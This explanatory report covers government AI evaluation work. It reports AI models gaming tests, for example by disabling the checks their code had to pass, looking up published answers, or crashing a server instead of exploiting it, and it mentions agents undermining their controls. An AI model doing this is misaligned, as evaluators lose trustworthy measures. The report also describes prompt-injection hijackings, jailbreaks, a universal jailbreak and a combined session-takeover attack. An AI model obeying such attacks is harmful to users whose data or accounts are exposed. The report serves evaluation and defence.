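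The weakness arises because developers build agents so that the language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an incoming email as a single input. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so an instruction that a stranger writes in the email may work as well as one from the user.

### The hijacking experiments

The staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It gives the agent mock tools in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, the messaging service Slack, and banking. Each trial pairs an ordinary user request with a harmful task that an attacker has planted in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. The agent ran on the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which was among the models that had best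 resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

The staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding kinds of harm it didn't cover. The new tasks were to run a program from an untrusted address, send a user's files in bulk to a stranger, and email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with each.

The main experiment compared old attacks with new ones. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the Institute and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on other tasks they had set aside, so that they could not tailor an attack to the tasks used to measure it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the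 red-teamers had not written them for those.

Both measurements used the same model. A developer who ran only the old attacks would have concluded that the agent resisted about nine in ten attacks, although a determined attacker would have succeeded four times in five. The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, so Anthropic had made progress, but against a narrower threat than a reader would infer from the score.

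Testers therefore have to write new attacks for each model. This takes a lot of work and makes scores harder to compare, since a model may look weaker only because the red-teamers put more effort into attacking it. The experiment also covered only one model and tried no new defence. It found a weakness and a flaw in how people measured that weakness, which is useful to whoever builds the next safeguard.

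### What happens when an attacker tries again

AgentDojo gives each attack one attempt. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.11 and *k* = 25, that chance is 1 − 0.89^25, or about 95%.

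The Institute tested this on five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% after 25 tries. The formula would have predicted almost exactly 100% after 25 tries.

The formula's estimate is too high because 57% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. More tries help little on a task that nearly always succeeds and not at all on one that never does. Suppose, hypothetically, that four of the five tasks each succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did. The average on the first try would be 57%. After 25 tries, the four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth still would not have, so the success rate would be 80%. The 11% figure may have the same problem, as the table shows using three imaginary sets of scenarios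 with that average.

| Success rate on a single try | Average after 25 tries |
|---|---|
| 11% in every scenario | 95% |
| 22% in half of the scenarios, zero in the rest | 50% |
| 100% in 11% of the scenarios, zero in the rest | 11% |

A single average is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a patient attacker, and testers need to repeat each attack and report each task separately. Separate results also show which failures matter. CAISI found that the agent often ran the malicious program, which could enable many other attacks. It seldom completed the data theft, but one successful theft would do far more damage than a dozen harmless emails.

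### A public contest in breaking agents

Specialists take a long time to write new attacks for every model, but a contest can collect many at once. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one over three weeks in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

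The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or managing a smart home, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. To count, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In one scenario, the agent was looking for urgent messages in a user's inbox. The attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user would have seen a normal-looking answer and missed the deadline.

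Every model failed at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the Institute's 81%, because the contest counted every rough draft by every participant, while the Institute counted finished attacks. At least one participant eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The researchers excluded four trial scenarios from these counts. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

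More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains its models matters more than their capability.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that first succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with little time would therefore learn most from attacks that have beaten the toughest model. Those attacks are also the most dangerous to publish, and the researchers released only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on any closed model.

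One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness developers can't fix by patching one model at a time. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides the agent's actions.

The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information a criminal would have to find out. But they had only one turn, so they could not adjust to the agent's response. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode turned off.

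The Institute played a modest part in the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that CAISI staff contributed to the method of analysis and would receive data for improving their own tests. The UK institute and several developers sponsored the contest and helped design the scenarios, so it would probably have gone ahead without the US Institute. Participating developers received the attacks that had worked on their own models, which is the most direct way the contest could lead to a safeguard sooner. To show that it did, someone would have to attack a model before and after its developer trained it on that data.

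Gray Swan has repeated the contest, which helps keep the attacks current. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and names the Institute among the partners.

### Models that cheat on tests

A model can also get a good score without doing the task. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the Institute's old test records for such cases in 2025. They say a model cheats when it exploits a flaw in how testers built a task, so that its score no longer reflects the skill the testers meant to measure. They count this as cheating whether or not the model "knew" it was breaking a rule.

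They distinguish two forms of cheating: solution contamination, in which the model obtains the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automated grader without solving the problem. The table gives the share of test runs in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark and intended task | What the model did instead | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: solve hacking puzzles | Found published answers online | 0.3% |
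| SWE-bench Verified: repair old software bugs | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repair old software bugs | Disabled the checks that its code had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, the Institute's version: exploit a known flaw | Crashed the server by overloading it | 4.8% |

A language model first searched the records, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating that the study reports. The search may have missed some cases, so the figures are minimums. They also can't be used to rank the models, because the Institute had run the tests for other purposes, with different models and different numbers of attempts. Failed cheating was far more common than successful cheating. On Cybench, CAISI found that every model it examined for guessing had tried at least once to guess the secret answer, and none had guessed right.

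Cheating on even a few percent of tasks can matter on a hard test. If a model solves 20% of the tasks legitimately and cheats on another 5%, its score overstates its skill by a quarter. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* points out that cheating also puts models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage. It cites the testing company Scale AI, which found models looking up answers and saw performance fall by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

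A developer that adds safeguards once a model reaches some level of hacking skill may add them too early if the score includes copied answers. Cutting off the internet removes the copied answers, but the score may then understate the danger, since a real attacker's agent can look things up too. Before choosing the rules, testers have to decide whether they want to measure what a model can do on its own or what it can do when it can look things up.

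Hamin and Edelman advise testers to read their test records, close loopholes, put the rules in the model's instructions, and agree on what each benchmark allows. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a later UK study of cybersecurity tests tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited.

### Guidance on misuse, benchmarks and incidents

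NIST's guidance documents are meant to pass such lessons on to other testers, and each covers a different problem. NIST AI 800-1 covers misuse, where the developer of a powerful general-purpose model has to judge what criminals or hostile states could do with it and reduce that risk, usually before any harm has occurred. The Institute drafted the document in 2024 under Biden's executive order. In a public comment, Stanford (2024) called its recommendations useful and practical but asked for similar guidance for the other companies in the supply chain, because a model's developer is not always best placed to act. For example, a company that builds a chemistry assistant on someone else's model may know much more about its customers than the developer does.

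The draft NIST AI 800-2, which the Institute released for comment in January 2026, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer marks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that consistent practices for making such tests valid and repeatable are only beginning to emerge. Two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because only one let it search the web. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under the draft, testers should write down what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or only stands in for it, and how they will use the result. They should also guard against cheating, report the uncertainty in their scores, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

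Princeton University researchers replied that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and asked the Institute to make reliability a separate goal of evaluation. An agent that handles 95 out of 100 invoices correctly may be useless to an accountant who can't predict which five it will get wrong.

A companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Buyers usually care about the general figure, which is less certain because a different set of questions would have given a different score. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that account for differences between questions, and it demonstrated them on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

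Testing an AI agent can be dangerous when the agent is capable enough to escape its limits. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten voluntary practices that the three agencies issued in autumn 2026 for incidents during training and evaluation. They cover incidents in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines the rules or controls around it. The steps include shutting down the behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

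### Measuring uplift with people

A benchmark can show that a model answers many chemistry questions correctly, but not that it would help a person with bad intentions get further. The Institute addressed this gap in NIST SP 2400-801, a draft on uplift published in November 2026. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise distinguishes most existing methods, which compare AI systems with one another, from uplift studies, which measure what a system changes for its users.

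Researchers can measure how much a model helps people do a dangerous task by running a randomised trial. They recruit volunteers of similar skill and randomly assign them to groups. One group can use only the internet, and another can use the internet and the model. Everyone attempts the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, and judges who don't know who had the model mark the results. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their results is probably due to the model. Researchers can also test the model's safeguards by adding a group that uses the model with them switched on.

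Suppose each of three groups has 200 people (all figures here are invented). With the internet alone, 10% complete the task; with the unprotected model, 20% do; and with the protected model, 12% do.

| Comparison | Difference, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model against internet alone | 10 | 3 to 17 |
| Unprotected model against protected model | 8 | 1 to 15 |
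| Protected model against internet alone | 2 | −4 to 8 |

The trial shows that the model helps and that the safeguards reduce the help. It can't show whether they remove all of it, because the interval in the last row includes both zero and an uplift nearly as large as the original. A trial with 600 volunteers is already expensive, and it leaves most of the uncertainty that matters to a regulator unresolved.

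Larger groups would narrow the intervals but would not fix the other problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sorts these problems using a standard social science framework of four kinds of validity, and adds a fifth principle on openness and repeatability. Statistical validity concerns the intervals above. Internal validity suffers if people in the internet-only group secretly use a chatbot. Construct validity is in doubt if the harmless task lacks the step that makes the dangerous one hard. External validity is the most troubling in security work, because what a paid volunteer does in a weekend is a poor guide to what a determined group could do in a year.

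### Who has taken up the methods

The strongest sign that others use these methods is in software. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* provides testers with the hijacking framework through a British government library and credits the US office with extending it. Anyone can install it without repeating the repairs that the Institute's staff made. NIST also cited the experiments in the Federal Register (2026) when it asked for information on agent security, though an agency's citation of its own work is weak evidence of influence.

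The guidance has also reached institutes abroad. In December 2025 the Institute hosted members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, in San Diego. CAISI (2026) later reported that their preliminary consensus reflected much of the Institute's own work. That is the host's own assessment, but the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated evaluations, does cite the AI 800-2 draft.

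DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is the first product of a research agreement between the Institute and Scale AI. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. If the questions are treated as a random sample of similar ones, that top score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so small gaps between leading models could be due to chance.

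Models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use, and Scale's researchers found no tendency for them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Developers could use this finding to improve how models decide when to refuse. Answering a flagged question was not necessarily a failure, because most people who ask about making a compound have an honest reason. Scale describes the benchmark as measuring uplift to novices, but no novices took part, and accurate answers are at most one part of uplift.

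The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them. Both are advantages of working with a public agency. The pace is less impressive, since the partners announced their agreement in February 2025 and took about 20 months to release the benchmark, in October 2026. Scale says it could now repeat the process in other fields.

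In July 2026, NIST applied the same idea of secret questions more widely with its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data secret makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers, but outsiders have to trust NIST that the questions are good.

The Institute's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), announced in 2026, supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out models, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The Institute supplies tools and advice on choosing benchmarks and testing models in real office work, and the two plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Separately, the GSA proposed a contract clause that would let the government test suppliers'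 systems not only for safety but also for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results. If a department rejected a model or made a supplier fix one because of such a test, that would be much better evidence of uptake than a checklist.

Other researchers can reuse the Institute's work only if they can see it. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the Institute had stopped publishing its research, although the uplift draft came out later that month.

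### From the test to real use

A controlled test is the best way to find out whether one version of a safeguard works better than another, because testers can run the same attacks on both and change nothing else. A single successful attack also proves that a safeguard fails, but testers can't prove that it will hold, because there may be a better attack they haven't thought of. NIST lists the distinction between average reliability and worst-case performance among the open questions in evaluation, and the worst case usually matters most for security.

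The number of real victims also depends on how many attacks agents encounter. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each read 2,000 emails and web pages a day, and one in 10,000 of those carries an attack, its agents face 200 attacks a day. At a 0.5% success rate, the lowest in Gray Swan's contest, about one attack a day would hijack an agent. If only one in ten million emails or pages carried an attack, the same safeguard would allow about one hijacking every 2.7 years. Real attackers would also have a different success rate from contestants, and they would send more attacks if attacks proved profitable.

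The evidence of how often attacks occur is in the logs of the companies that build and run agents, and the Institute has no power to demand those logs. AgentDojo and contests cannot provide this evidence.

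## Government tests of frontier models before and after release

When a developer cooperates, the Institute's staff can attack the real product instead of a simulation, and the developer can fix the flaws they find. The Institute has obtained this access through written agreements since 2024. The tests that followed provide the most direct evidence that a government office has helped put a safeguard in place sooner, though most of the results remain unpublished.

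### The agreements

The Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the Institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies to study how to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda of understanding were not legally binding.

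Before that, the Institute had depended on tests run by others. In June 2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the Americans. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic inferred that the British testers had only shallow access. The critic worried that a model may refuse a question about a pathogen that it could answer. Testers who can't switch off the refusals may conclude that the model is harmless, and users with more time may later find a way around the refusals.

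The current terms partly address that objection. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to CAISI, developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

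Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American frontier developers were now taking part. Anthropic had stayed in even though the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in March for refusing to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits over the dispute were still running. Anthropic could have withdrawn from the tests, and its continued cooperation suggests that it saw some value in them.

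The agreements have purposes besides safeguards. CAISI says they are meant to support voluntary product improvements and to inform the government about what AI can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones. An evaluation can inform the government without changing the product.

Trump's June 2026 order left testing voluntary, and on August 3 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The White House did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS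 News, 2026) reported that the text was still secret in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework changes the Institute's agreements or how it divides the work between the Institute and the intelligence agencies.

### From access to feedback

In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes (both then abbreviated AISI) jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their report gives the clearest description of how a test runs (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff began with a small set of practice tasks. They read the records by hand to find failures caused by the test rather than the model, such as a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction, and adjusted the set-up. Then they ran the full set of tasks and reviewed the results. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release and published the report four weeks after it.

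In many of the tasks, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. They repeated this until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. On the hacking challenges, the model had ten attempts and passed if it succeeded at least once, because a real hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

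The practice stage was important when the institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model a few weeks later. The early version they received often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, because otherwise the scores would have partly measured its formatting. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

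Short access also limits what testers can find. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find ways to get better performance from the Claude model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly than the institutes had. The institutes had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a patient user with a larger budget might get further. They cautioned against reading their results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

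### The joint tests of 2024

The table gives results from both tests, taken from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. It shows each model's score next to that of the best comparison model. The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its earlier version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Claude.

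| Tester and task | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

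The third row shows how much the agent improved another model, on a scale where 100% is the best result humans had achieved. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

The Institute also tested practical biology with multiple-choice questions. Given software for analysing DNA, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them at reading tables from research papers, but did clearly worse on laboratory protocols, planning how to clone DNA and reading figures. The questions covered ordinary research rather than weapons, and US AISI and UK AISI suggested that trials with people in a laboratory would be more informative about real harm. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results.

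Most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The upgraded Claude solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks in the first report and 46% of 13 in the second, but in sets that small, one task changes the score by more than seven points. In the report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give two figures for that model at this level, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results.

o1 made the clearest gain on the public hacking challenges. It solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped review the records of these attempts. Models have since become far better at hacking, so these scores are now of historical interest.

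The test of Claude's safeguards is more relevant to whether the Institute speeds up protection. The staff tried to jailbreak the model, using specially written inputs to make it answer requests it was supposed to refuse. An automated grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional help). With no attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but under each of the Institute's four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

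The British institute had written one of those attacks for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the British tests, it got the upgraded model to comply with 78% of one set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 98% within five tries. It barely affected the model's accuracy on hard science questions, so an attacker would not have to settle for worse answers. Another public attack was less effective on the upgraded model, where its success rate within 20 tries was 19%, down from 53% on the old version.

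Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model on October 22, 2024, but the institutes did not report any fixes that Anthropic made in response. They measured a weakness in the model's safeguards, said it resembled weaknesses in other companies' models, and left Anthropic to decide how to respond. The case shows that a company could receive bad results from a government test and still release the model.

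The o1 test did not cover safeguards, and the version the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for release. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its system card, which describes the model's risks and safety testing, but left out the results. The institutes published them in their own report 13 days after the release.

### Flaws that the companies fixed

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of flaws that the two institutes had found in its systems. These accounts also describe repairs, which the 2024 reports did not.

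The best-documented case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. The American staff had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the staff found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session, then posed as the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

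The flaws looked useless at first because other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. The Institute's staff got past those protections by combining the flaws, which were traditional software flaws, with an agent hijacking attack like those in their earlier experiments. The full attack worked about half the time. The staff had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. They immediately reported the attack to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

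CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws harmless, while OpenAI says the Institute's own team had. If CyberScoop is right, the Institute deserves more credit, because it corrected a mistake made by OpenAI. But OpenAI's account is first-hand, and CyberScoop was summarising it.

The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, it attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again, with meetings roughly every week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

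Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the system Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, but it does not separate their findings. The most serious finding was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. It disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

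| Flaw | Found by | Company's response | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | US | Fixed | Within one business day |
| Over a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK | Some led to changes in the product, enforcement or classifiers | Repeated rounds, May to August 2025 |
| False claims of human review that got past Anthropic's classifiers | US and UK | Patched | Not given |
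| Universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations | US and UK | Redesigned the safeguard | Not given |
| Harmful requests in ciphers or altered spelling | US and UK | Improved detection | Not given |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the American office because it includes a named product, a working attack, a repair and a date. The repair time does not show how much earlier the safeguard arrived, because nobody knows when OpenAI's own testers would have found the flaws. But OpenAI called the attack novel and credited the Institute's mix of cybersecurity and machine learning skills, which makes it less likely that its own staff would have found the flaws early.

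Anthropic's redesign may have been more useful than the quick repair because it addressed a whole class of attacks. But outsiders can't tell when it happened or which government's testers prompted it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mentions improvements that resulted from research the American office did in partnership with the British one, but it doesn't separate the two offices' contributions either.

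Both companies thought that deep access made the testers more effective. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected and described how its safeguards worked. It also shared the scores that its classifiers gave to each attempt, so the testers could see whether a change in wording had brought them closer to success. OpenAI gave the British team similar help and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise says that the institute's evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

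This kind of access finds more flaws, but a criminal would struggle to find some of them, as OpenAI acknowledged about the British findings. Counting vulnerabilities therefore overstates how many attacks the testing prevented. This is less of a concern in the ChatGPT Agent case because the Institute attacked the released product, although its early access had taught it how the system was built.

The British testers came close to comparing OpenAI's safeguards before and after the repairs. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the protections, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. They judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but OpenAI gave no success rates.

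Safeguards were also improving for other reasons. OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in the same period. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, told CyberScoop that commercial models had become harder to jailbreak with each release. A before-and-after comparison would have to separate the effect of the government's reports from that trend. The companies also chose what to disclose, and had an interest in presenting themselves as careful partners of two governments.

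### The first evaluation of DeepSeek

The Institute has no testing agreement with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. It can test DeepSeek's models without one because the company publishes their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run them.

On September 30, 2025, the Institute published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that the Institute had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American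 frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

When the staff used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, but also shows a very large gap.

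The performance gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The Institute also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, a measurement requested in the Action Plan.

Judging risk from the hijacking result requires a base rate. If attacks succeed against the American models 1% of the time, a twelvefold difference means they succeed against DeepSeek 12% of the time, but if the American rate is 6%, DeepSeek's is 72%. A company might accept a 12% rate with a second layer of protection, but it would be reckless to accept 72%.

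Another difficulty is that the staff probably did not access all the models in the same way. TechRepublic says that they ran the models from their weights, not through the vendors' services. That must be true of DeepSeek and could be true of gpt-oss, which also has public weights. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4, so the staff probably tested those through the companies' services, which can include filters that downloaded weights lack. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between running a Chinese model itself and renting an American service, but less fair as a measure of how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

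Refusals also offer less protection in any model with public weights, from any country, because a determined user can retrain the model to stop refusing. Resistance to hijacking is more important for these models because hijacking harms the honest user who installed the model.

The cost comparison attracted criticism too. NIST's headline claim was that DeepSeek's models cost more, because one American model performed similarly for 35% less on average. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* points out that this was a smaller model, chosen to match DeepSeek's performance, and adds that the Institute explained its choice and acknowledged the comparison's limits. It is reasonable to compare the prices of models that perform similarly, but the result doesn't support a general claim that Chinese models are expensive.

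Secretary Lutnick said in the announcement that the report showed American AI to be dominant and reliance on foreign AI to be "dangerous and shortsighted". But the staff had tested only three models from one Chinese company, which isn't enough to support a conclusion about all foreign AI. A reader could also reasonably suspect that an office with orders to defend American leadership would choose tests that favoured American products, though the raw security gap is too wide for the choice of tests to explain easily, and outsiders had seen something similar before.

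Eight months earlier, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). People following the subject already knew that R1's safeguards were weak. The Institute also tested newer DeepSeek models, compared DeepSeek's models with several American ones, and ran the hijacking tests. These additions could help a business decide not to install a DeepSeek model, or to add more safeguards if it did. The Institute reported no fixes by DeepSeek, and it had no arrangement with the company like the one that got ChatGPT Agent fixed in a day.

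### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

The Institute evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimates that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The published results cover capabilities and cost but include no figures for hijacking or harmful requests, so they don't show whether DeepSeek had improved its safeguards since 2025.

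The staff estimated the gap with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams, treating the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The staff found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

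DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, the staff compared DeepSeek's score with those of earlier American models and found that it was close to that of GPT-5, released about eight months before.

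The size of the gap depends heavily on the subject, as this selection of scores shows.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Repairing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
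| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's own report rated V4 Pro more favorably, as roughly level with American models released only two months earlier. The disagreement is mostly about which benchmarks to use. V4 Pro did well in science and mathematics but fell behind on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report left out. A critic could accuse either side of choosing tests that suited it.

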